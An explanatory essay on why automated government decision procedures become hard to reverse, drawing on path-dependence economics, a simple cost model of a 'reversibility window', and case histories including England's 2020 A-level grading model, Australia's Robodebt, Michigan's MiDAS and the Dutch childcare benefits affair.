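# How quickly automated administrative decision procedures become hard to reverse

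## What is an automated administrative decision, and what does reversing one involve?

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes about a particular person or firm. For example, a tax office assesses what someone owes, a benefits agency grants or refuses a payment, a border authority issues a visa, or a traffic agency sends a fine. Legislatures write the general rules, and agencies apply them to individual cases, many millions of times a year in large countries. Private lenders do something similar when they grant or refuse credit.

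An automated decision procedure is a routine that uses software to make, or largely settle, an official decision about a person. Computers have helped with these decisions since the 1960s, and in some agencies they now do nearly all of the work. Governments have dropped some of these procedures within days of a public outcry and kept others running for years after the first warning. How quickly a procedure becomes hard to reverse depends partly on the software, and probably more on what else the agency has changed to accommodate it.

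### Deciding and advising

People disagree about what counts as an automated administrative decision. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) describe a New York City task force that spent its first months unable to agree on what it was meant to study, including whether an Excel spreadsheet could qualify. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) offer a workable definition in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*. They surveyed state and local government in New South Wales, Australia, and included any system that makes the final decision, recommends one, guides an official through the steps, or supplies a preliminary assessment or facts that shape the outcome. They defined it this broadly because a system that only advises can still close off options for the official who uses it.

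Four kinds of software fill these roles:

- Coded rules are instructions that a programmer writes out in full: if income is below this line and the applicant lives alone, pay this amount.
- A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to do something the agency wants to find or prevent, such as fraud or reoffending. Police in New South Wales scored people this way to choose targets for a programme of close policing, and later their intelligence system drew up the shortlist automatically.
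- With a machine-learned model, nobody writes the rule. A training program finds a pattern that links facts to outcomes in past cases, and the resulting model applies the pattern to new ones. Many newer risk scores come from such models.
- A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on large amounts of text. It can read a case file, look up records, apply written guidance and draft or issue a decision, without a programmer having laid down each step.

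Any of these systems may make decisions or only advise. Learned models are harder to interpret than written rules, as Levy and colleagues point out, so their faults may take longer to find. But simple code can also do a lot of harm. Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, used an automated system to issue garnishee orders, which take a debt straight from a person's bank account. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Weatherall and colleagues report a senior barrister's advice that the system ran unlawfully from early 2016 to March 2019, because no authorised person had gone through the reasoning that the law required. The agency then added a human to the process, but doubt remained over whether that was enough, since a person can take part in the process without making the decision.

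### Where the discretion went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computerising a large agency affects discretion, the room an official has to choose between lawful outcomes. Its main case is the Dutch student grant. For decades the officials who awarded grants knew many of their students, sometimes rang them up, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also used their discretion in ways few people would defend now, such as giving a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

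In the mid-1960s the department installed computers to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before, so the computers' share of the work grew. By the early 1980s officials mostly just accepted or rejected the computer's proposed decisions. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and a new agency employed form processors in place of grant officers. The computer now made the decisions, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, the agency got income data from the tax authority, and the form processors' jobs began to disappear too.

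Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. They mainly argue that discretion survives the change but passes to system designers, legal staff and IT specialists, who now choose how to turn a vague term in a statute into code. The designers of the grants system, for example, coded one reading of the travel-expense rules, which an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading affects every applicant until someone changes the program, whereas a caseworker's affects only the cases that person handles.

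The argument rests on only two Dutch agencies and covers only large organisations that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about constitutional control, and they saw gains in legality and equal treatment. Their dates are still useful for studying reversal. In the late 1960s the grants department could have switched off its computers and gone back to typing. After 1986 a return to individual judgment would have required a new statute and a new staff, so in this case reversal became harder over about twenty years.

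In their other case, speeding fines, the change was much faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and if necessary a judge each weighed the circumstances. A single reform then moved the offence from criminal to administrative law, set fixed fines and gave the work to a central collection agency, which turned camera data into penalties without human intervention. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the new one, the law did not allow this and the agency had no means of doing it. A reform like this can make the old method unavailable as soon as the new one starts.

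### What there is to undo

"Turning the system off" can mean at least four different things. An agency can stop using the procedure. It can change the supplier or the model behind it. It can restore the rules, staff and budgets that it changed when it automated. It can also correct past decisions by refunding fines, paying refused benefits and reopening rejected applications. An agency may do one of these without doing the others.

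Reversal here means ending a procedure and either returning to human decisions or adopting different rules. Changing only the supplier or the model is replacement. The Dutch grants agency reorganised extensively around 1996, after complaints from students and staff and computer problems. It took a new name and began to build a new organisation-wide system, but no grant officers came back, so this was replacement. Reversal can also be partial. The New South Wales police stopped applying their targeting programme to young people in 2023 but could still use it on adults.

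Agencies seem to rarely end automated systems outright. State bodies in New South Wales reported 136 automated systems to Weatherall and colleagues. Of these, 89 were in use, 45 were in pilot, in development or planned, and one had ended in the previous three years. This is weak evidence, since only 77 of 206 organisations answered the voluntary survey, and officials may forget, or prefer not to list, a system they have dropped. The low count also doesn't show that agencies are unable to end their systems, because many of the systems may work well.

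### Four delays and a window

The time it takes to reverse a faulty procedure breaks down into four delays.

- Detection time runs from launch to the first documented warning that the procedure is faulty or unlawful.
- Decision time runs from that warning to the decision, or court order, to stop.
- Shutdown time runs from the decision to stop to the last case the procedure decides.
- Repair time runs from shutdown until the agency has corrected or compensated past decisions.

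These four steps are listed separately because they depend on different things. Detection depends on who can see the results and has something to compare them with. Ministers, managers and courts mostly make the decision to stop. Shutdown requires a fallback (a working alternative, usually human) that can take over the cases. Repair requires records that show who lost what.

The reversibility window is the period after launch when reversing the procedure is still feasible and worthwhile. If the agency takes longer than this to detect a problem and decide what to do about it, it may keep a procedure it accepts is bad, which economists call lock-in.

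Measuring these delays involves judgment. Insiders often know of a fault before anyone writes it down, so documents tend to overstate how long it took somebody to notice. Hindsight is also a problem, because most new systems attract warnings and people remember the ones that came true.

### England's A-level grades, August 2020

A-level exams decide most university places in England. On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing, and had ranked both that option and a postponement above calculated grades. Ministers chose calculated grades and wanted results to follow a similar pattern to other years.

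Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers gave each pupil a grade in each subject and ranked the pupils. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. Roughly, a school's past results determined how many of each grade it got, and the teachers' ranking determined which pupils got them. For groups of fewer than 15, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. This benefited private schools because their classes were smaller.

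Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised about 2.3%, according to the education magazine Tes (2020).

Detection took no time because the warning came before the launch. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), published on 11 July, warned that the model might treat some institutions unfairly. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, later recalled that the report had also urged Ofqual to publish the details immediately. Ofqual published them on results day.

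Ofqual, the regulator, also knew of weaknesses. Its chair, Roger Taylor, estimated in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that about 0.2% of grades were at risk because a bright pupil attended a school with poor past results. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of those grades were wrong, and left them to appeals. The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, blamed anomalies that Ofqual "had not anticipated". This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account that Ofqual had kept the department informed of the risks throughout. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reports that the regulators had checked results mostly for groups and that people had looked at few individual results before release, which is a likely reason the regulators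 did not act on the weaknesses they knew about.

Decision time was 37 days from the committee's report, but only four of those fell after results day. Scotland had already abandoned its calculated grades on 11 August (Research Professional News, *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*). Williamson responded by promising appeals based on mock exams. Taylor described what followed in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Ofqual published rules for the mock appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to object to them, and the board met at around ten. By then it could see that appeals would give perhaps 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades, but slowly, while university places filled up. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to give up the model, and the government announced the decision on Monday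 17 August.

The model's shutdown was almost immediate but not complete. Pupils received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The government's guidance, *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020), confirms that the same rule applied to the GCSE results, for mostly 16-year-olds, on 20 August. The model was therefore still setting a few grades three days after the decision to stop using it, though only where that helped the pupil.

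Correcting the grades took two days, but finding university places for the affected students took several weeks. Revised A-level grades reached schools on 19 August, and that day the admissions service, UCAS (2020), reported that 160,000 students in England had received higher grades. About 15,000 of them now met the terms of a first-choice university that had turned them down. The government lifted its caps on student numbers, and universities agreed to honour offers or, where courses were full, to defer places, which delayed those students by a year. By 11 September, according to UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020), 87% of a similar group of up to 15,000 across the UK had a place at one of their original choices or somewhere comparable, and fewer than 10% had no place.

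Few agencies could have reversed a decision this quickly. Ofqual could mainly because teachers' grades were already available. Its model needed teachers' judgments as an input, so exam boards had collected more than 5 million of them in early June. Had the model relied on past exam results alone, officials would have had to start collecting teachers' assessments in mid-August, with schools on holiday and university terms a few weeks away.

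Other circumstances also made the grades easier to reverse. They were all released on one morning, so the anger came all at once and no new cases accumulated. Ofqual had designed the model for a single summer, and nobody had dismissed the examiners or rewritten the law on the assumption that it would stay. Each pupil kept the higher grade, so the correction left none of them worse off, and no one had to repay money.

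Teachers' grades, the fallback, were not obviously better than the model's. Ofqual had calculated that using them alone would raise the share of A-levels graded A* from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and some teachers were more generous than others. David Simmonds, a member of the committee, said in September that he was getting more complaints about the U-turn than about the original A-level results. Grading standards did not return to roughly their old level until 2023. Schools Week (2023) gives the share of A and A* grades as 25.2% in 2019, 44.3% in 2021 and 26.5% in 2023. Most of that delay was due to the pandemic, which led to exams being cancelled again in 2021, rather than to the withdrawal of the model. Ministers could accept a loose set of grades for one year because they expected normal exams to return. The Dutch grants agency after 1986 could not expect a similar return to normal,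 and it had no database of human judgments to fall back on.

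## Why would reversal get harder with time?

England dropped its grading model within days, whereas the Dutch grants agency could not easily go back after twenty years of computerising. Two examples prove little, but they fit an idea economists and political scientists have studied since the 1980s, that some choices become harder to reverse the longer they are in place. Most of this work is about typewriters, video recorders and political institutions, and not all of it applies to software that decides cases.

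### Increasing returns

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to stop the typebars jamming. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, with a layout close to the modern one. QWERTY, named after its top row, was not well established at first. The United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

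David puts this down to three features of the trade after touch typing arrived in the late 1880s:

- Machines and skills depended on each other. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its keyboard, and a typist gained most by learning the keyboard that employers had.
- The whole system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it.
- Investment in skill was nearly irreversible, because a typist who had learned one layout by touch could not cheaply learn another.

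By the 1890s manufacturers could fit almost any keyboard at little cost, but retraining typists had become expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. In a public agency, the code may likewise be the easiest part to change, and the hardest may be retraining staff who have forgotten how to work without it.

Arthur (1983) formalized this kind of story in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. People arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose someone prefers A by a margin m, and each earlier adoption adds r to a technology's value. That person will still choose B once it is more than m/r adoptions ahead. Because people arrive in random order, the lead moves up and down at random. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that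 everyone who arrives afterward chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift the result. A numerical example from that article helps explain why, though Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reproduce it in *Path Dependence* to criticise it. Technology A pays its first adopter 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after, although after 100 adoptions A pays only 20 and B would have paid 34. At the start, a subsidy of just over 6 would have tipped the first person towards B. After 50 adoptions of A it would take just over 11, and after 100 just over 16. The subsidy needed after n adoptions is therefore just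 over 6 + 0.1n, which combines a fixed amount with one that grows with use.

An agency decides every year whether to keep an automated procedure, and other bodies decide whether to connect to its system. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and each has a likely counterpart in an automated agency. The first is a large set-up cost, after which each further use is cheap. The second is learning, since staff get better at working with a system they use daily. The third is coordination, which often takes the form of a data dependency, where other systems need the procedure's outputs or supply data it can't get elsewhere. The fourth is expectation. Managers who expect the procedure to continue stop training caseworkers and budget for fewer of them, and this institutional reliance makes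 the procedure more likely to continue.

Pierson argues that past spending makes a procedure harder to reverse only because it still yields benefits, while an alternative would need a lot of new spending before it yielded any. The money already spent is not itself a cost of reversal, because the agency has lost it either way.

### Why politics makes it worse

Pierson argues that governments find it harder than firms to leave a bad path. A firm with a poor product loses customers to rivals, but a person whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly refused cannot apply to a competing agency. Performance is also harder to judge without prices and profits. Even when officials agree that something is wrong, they may not be able to tell which part of a complicated system is causing it.

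Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson recalls that in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on the distant finances of Social Security because they were "some other guy's problem". A minister who orders the reversal of an automated procedure likewise has to fund the new staff and deal with the disruption and the headlines, while a successor may well get the credit for a fairer system.

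Legislators also often use law to make their arrangements hard to overturn, partly to stop opponents from undoing them. The Dutch Student Finance Act had this effect, whether or not parliament intended it.

Pierson also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Governments can use their authority to make everyone switch at once, as Britain did with metric units, and markets cannot. Pierson considers this a modest example because the change was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to make it together. With an automated procedure, coordination is probably the smaller problem. A minister can order an agency to stop using its software immediately, but that won't bring back the caseworkers who used to make the decisions.

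### Cheap at first

When a private company supplies the software, its prices may also attract an agency. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say in *Coordination and Lock-In* that a buyer faces a switching cost when it must repeat for a new seller an investment it has already made for the old one, such as buying equipment, learning to use the product or setting up a working relationship. They cite a study by Greenstein which found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after allowing for other reasons to choose it.

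A simple model of switching costs has two periods and two identical suppliers who cannot commit to future prices. Suppose, for illustration, that providing a system costs either supplier 10 million a year and that moving from one supplier to the other would cost the agency 4 million. In the second year, the current supplier can charge just under 14 million, because the agency would spend 14 million in total to buy the rival's system at 10 million and move to it. Both suppliers expect this, so they compete for the first contract until its price falls to 6 million. The agency pays 20 million over the two years, which is what the system costs to provide. In general, the first price is the cost of provision minus the switching cost, and the second is the cost of provision plus the switching cost.

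So the low opening price does not necessarily cheat anyone, but Farrell and Klemperer warn that the outcome is usually worse than this. Buyers who can vary how much they buy will take too much while the price is low and too little once it is high, and competition for the first contract often fails to return all of the later profit to the buyer. The model also assumes that the buyer wants the product at either price, which might not be true of a government. An official who compares this year's 6 million with the wages of human caseworkers may choose to automate, even if a comparison with 10 million a year would have favoured keeping them.

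In this model, the supplier can later charge no more than the agency's best alternative would cost. An agency that can still decide cases by hand has an alternative that no supplier controls, so keeping that ability may save money even if the agency never uses it.

### Acting before the harm is known

Even if reversal is easiest at the beginning, acting early is difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that controlling it is expensive and slow. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma, and recommended favouring technologies that people could still correct after getting them wrong.

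The dilemma is weaker when warnings come before launch, as they did with England's grading model, but a minister who heeded every early warning would never automate anything.

Economists have tried to put a value on being able to change a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Development is permanent, whereas a preserved area can still be developed next year. If people expect to learn more in the meantime, developing now gives up the chance to use what they learn, and this loss matters even to a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), arguing that a firm that could wait should want more than a bare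 profit before it sinks money into a factory.

For an agency, the irreversible step is often dismissing the caseworkers rather than switching on the software. Suppose a procedure has an 80% chance of working well, which would be worth 50 million, and a 20% chance of doing 100 million of harm, and the agency will find out which after a year. If it has dismissed its caseworkers and can't go back, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 million. If it has kept them and can reverse a bad procedure for 20 million before the harm is done, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36 million. Keeping the caseworkers for that year is therefore worth up to 16 million.

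If the caseworkers' wages for the year exceed 16 million, the agency should let them go. Keeping them as a fallback is worth less if the agency might not notice the fault in time. If it has an even chance of noticing, the most it should pay falls to 8 million.

### A model of the window

A simple model can connect these costs to the delays in detecting a fault and deciding to stop. Let B be the benefit of reversal, which is mainly the harm it would prevent. Let C(t) be the cost of reversing t years after launch, and suppose that it grows steadily:

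C(t) = C0 + g·t

C0 is what reversal would cost on the first day, and g is the amount that each further year adds as staff leave, skills fade and other systems connect. Reversal is worthwhile as long as B is greater than C(t), so the reversibility window lasts

T = (B − C0) / g

All the figures below are invented, and the money is in millions.

| Situation | B | C0 | g per year | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
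| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 16 | 5 years |
| Cost grows twice as fast | 100 | 20 | 32 | 2.5 years |
| Agency counts only the harm it bears | 40 | 20 | 16 | 1.25 years |

Suppose officials take three years in all to detect the fault and decide what to do about it. In the starting case, they decide with two years to spare. If the cost of reversal grows twice as fast, they decide six months too late, even though they were no slower and the fault was no harder to see.

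In the last row, the procedure does 100 million of harm, but only 40 million of it falls on the agency, perhaps as appeals, complaints and staff time. The rest falls on the people whose cases the procedure got wrong. Reversal stops being worthwhile for the agency after fifteen months, but it remains worthwhile for society as a whole until the end of the fifth year. Between those two points, an agency that looks only at its own budget will keep a procedure that should be reversed, and will be able to support the decision with accurate figures.

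Refunds would widen this gap. A refund moves money from the government to someone it has wronged, so it leaves society hardly poorer, but the agency may have to pay it from its own budget. If stopping the procedure means admitting the fault, each new case increases the refunds the agency would owe. An extra 4 million a year in expected refunds would cut the agency's window from fifteen months to a year.

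Under the formula, if an agency prepared so well that reversal on the first day would cost nothing, the window in the starting case would grow only from 5 years to 6.25. Halving the yearly growth in cost instead would extend it to 10 years. With these numbers, at least, keeping the agency from slowly losing its alternatives is more useful than having a perfect exit plan at launch.

The straight line is probably the least realistic part of the model. A new statute or the closure of a regional office can suddenly raise the cost of reversal, which may barely change for long periods in between. The benefit of reversal can also rise with the number of cases, or shrink if the agency was going to retire the procedure soon anyway. The model also treats reversal as instant, but part of the harm would continue during a long shutdown.

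### Does survival prove lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis have spent much of their careers objecting to the kind of reasoning that would conclude an agency is stuck with a system because it is old and disliked. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, August Dvorak supervised the Navy study himself, and its design plainly favoured his keyboard. The argument continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many people's minds.

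The more general objection doesn't depend on keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that people tend to confuse. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but was a good choice. In the second, the choice turns out to have been a mistake, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, a better course was known and feasible, even after counting the cost of switching, and people still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are very common, but they consider only the third a real failure, and they argue that markets seldom allow it to last because someone can make money by fixing it. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could pay the first few people to adopt it and recover the money from the many who adopted it later.

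This argument is strong for video recorders but much weaker for tax offices, because nobody owns the better way of assessing tax and so nobody can profit from moving an agency to it. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that bad arrangements may last a long time where people cannot escape them through trade, and Pierson makes much the same point in reply to them. But Liebowitz and Margolis's standard of proof still applies to governments. Anyone claiming a failure has to name a specific remedy and show that its benefits exceed all of its costs, including the cost of administering it.

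The window model helps to apply this standard, because it turns the question into one about dates. Take the starting case, with its five-year window. If the first warning comes in year six, keeping the procedure is regrettable but may be the best anyone can do. If the warning comes in year two and the agency still does nothing, it has passed up a remedy that was available, and this remains true even if going back has since become too expensive. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these situations apart:

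- Estimates of what a particular alternative would cost, including the move. It isn't enough that a newer agency elsewhere has a better system, because that agency had no old one to leave.
- Dated documents that record who knew about the fault and the alternative, and when.
- An account of who would have paid for reversal and who would have gained. If officials turned it down to protect their own budget while claimants were losing far more, that points to a real failure.
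- What happened when a court or a scandal forced an agency to stop. If it managed for much less than it had predicted, the cost of leaving was smaller than it looked.

The last kind is the most persuasive because it gives an actual result instead of a forecast. It may also be misleading, since governments might give in soonest where stopping is easiest.

### When going back gets cheaper

The cost of reversal doesn't have to keep rising. In David's own story, the cost of fitting a different keyboard to a typewriter fell while the cost of retraining typists rose. Liebowitz and Margolis give a later example. In the 1980s, Apple's graphical operating system was easier to use than DOS, Microsoft's text-based one, but needed around fifteen times as much computing power to update the screen. Many people thought computer users were stuck with DOS. Once memory and processors became cheap, Microsoft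 added the same features to its own system and users moved over. They had stayed with DOS at least partly because it made sense to wait for prices to fall.

In public administration, better tools for reading old code or moving old records could similarly make it cheaper to change rules or suppliers. They would be less help to an agency that wants to return to human decisions but has nobody left who can make them.

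In the starting case, the cost of reversal reaches 116 million after six years, and the window for reversal has been closed for a year. If a new tool then cut the cost by 40 million, to 76 million, reversal would be worthwhile again. The cost would still grow by 16 million a year, so the window would close again eighteen months later. An agency that had settled the question in year five and never revisited it would miss this second window.

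## How long did it take to stop welfare systems that went wrong?

The window model depends on dates, and welfare scandals are a good source of them because courts and inquiries have examined the files. But these scandals are a biased sample, since nobody holds an inquiry into a faulty system that an agency quietly fixed in its first month.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a procedure used to find people whom Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, had overpaid. Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The procedure compared the earnings people reported to Centrelink with the yearly figure the tax office held from each employer. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four official names for the procedure between 2015 and 2019.

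Murphy (2021) explains the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment approving a settlement for some of the people affected. The software divided a person's yearly earnings evenly into fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported, it sent a letter requesting an explanation. Many people struggled to find payslips from several years earlier. If they sent too little information or didn't reply, the software treated the average as their actual earnings in every fortnight, and the department demanded that they repay the calculated overpayment.

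Averaging a year's earnings over 26 fortnights only works for people with steady earnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight until the financial year ends in June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while claiming, so they owe nothing. But the average is 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400. Over the 13 fortnights of the claim, the software would calculate a debt of A$5,200.

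Deanna Amato received A$2,882.20 in student payments for a few months in 2012, and had worked for a café during that financial year. In March 2018, according to her lawyer's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019), the department demanded A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10. The alleged debt was more than she had received in total, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received nothing. The letters went to an old address. In September 2018 the department took her whole tax refund, A$1,709.87, and she found out the following January. When she complained, the department removed the extra fortnight but still averaged her income, and set the debt at A$2,504.42 plus a penalty.

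The department did not ask Amato's employer and bank what she had earned in the relevant fortnights until after she sued. It then decided that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

In late 2014, before the launch, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed averaging to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Lawyers at Social Services gave the first warning, replying that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes a royal commission's account of what followed. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing stating that the law would have to change. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee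 approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a manager at Human Services intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, dates a pilot to April 2015, and Murphy says the main scheme began around 1 July that year. The time to detection was therefore zero. Accounts that begin in late 2016, when the department had moved the process online and was sending far more letters, leave out more than a year of unlawful debts.

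By the end of 2016 the complaints had reached the newspapers, and in January 2017 the department paused the procedure to improve it. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the procedure at this point. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes about benefits, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department neither changed its method nor appealed to a court. Murphy points out that an appeal would have settled whether averaging was lawful.

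In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the procedure was consistent with the legislation, and the procedure resumed. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The commission did not refer her or the Human Services manager for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

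The government acted only after individual claimants challenged their debts in court. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from robo-debt* records that Madeleine Masterton challenged hers in the Federal Court in February 2019. Amato's case followed. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November news broke that the department would stop raising debts on averages alone. The government conceded Amato's case six days later.

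The decision to stop the system came about five years after the first legal advice and nearly three years after the pause in January 2017. Shutting it down then seems to have taken only days. Centrelink could still compare its records with tax data afterwards, but it needed other evidence before demanding money.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Refunds began on 27 July 2020, eight months after the stop. By the time the two sides settled that November, the government had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected.

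Compensation has taken much longer. In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. He had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants used them to try to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, eight years and eight months after the procedure stopped, and much of that time was spent establishing what officials had known.

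### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Some discrepancies arose because the software, much like Robodebt, spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the person was out of work. The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could automatically determine that they had committed fraud. The agency then reclaimed the benefit with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

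In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. Lawyers for the unemployed had noticed the problem before then, so detection probably took at most eighteen months. The automated findings ended around August 2015. That date fits the settlement terms published by the State of Michigan (2023), which cover automated findings made from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015. The procedure therefore lasted less than two years and ended only about four months after the lawsuit.

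The agency kept the rest of MiDAS and put people back into the decisions on fraud. According to a 2018 article by Robert Charette in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the agency's own review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. Adding a person might have roughly halved the error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate is still terrible for fraud accusations.

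By August 2017 the state had finished its review and was returning about US$21 million, but it fought claims for further damages. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the case continued under two attorneys general, although the second, Dana Nessel, had criticised the agency's conduct while running for office. The state supreme court ruled for the claimants in the summer of 2022, both sides announced a US$20 million settlement that October, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

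Some accounts treat the end of the automated findings and the end of the lawsuit as one event. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, writes that starting MiDAS took one administrative decision and that reversing it took nine years and a US$20 million settlement. Nine years is roughly the length of the lawsuit, which Bridge Michigan also puts at nearly nine, but the automated findings stopped before most of that time had passed. The 2015 date is therefore the relevant one for how hard it was to turn the procedure off, while 2024 is relevant to how long its victims waited.

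About 40,000 people faced false accusations, but only a little over 3,000 of them shared the settlement. Michigan law gave people six months to notify the state of a claim. The lawyers filed the case in September 2015, which was too late for anyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March that year to claim damages.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove that they had paid their own share of the cost, so a parent missing a receipt for a few hundred euros could end up owing tens of thousands.

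From 2013 the authority used a machine-learned model to choose which applications to examine. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they were not told why a score was high. For part of this period the model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020.

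Parents could also lose their payments without being flagged by the model. Officials investigated whole childcare agencies that they suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to every parent who used them. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on one such investigation, which had affected more than 200 families, and told the authority to compensate them. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had reached much the same conclusion in a memo in March 2017. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

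Two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, dropped its support for reclaiming the whole allowance. The junior finance minister resigned that December. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned over a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

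If the Ombudsman's report counts as the first warning, detection took about four years and the decision to stop took about three. But the report criticised how officials treated parents. Nobody outside the authority knew much about the model, and most people who lost their allowance could not have known that software had picked them out. For the model alone, it may be fairer to say that detection took seven years and the decision almost no time.

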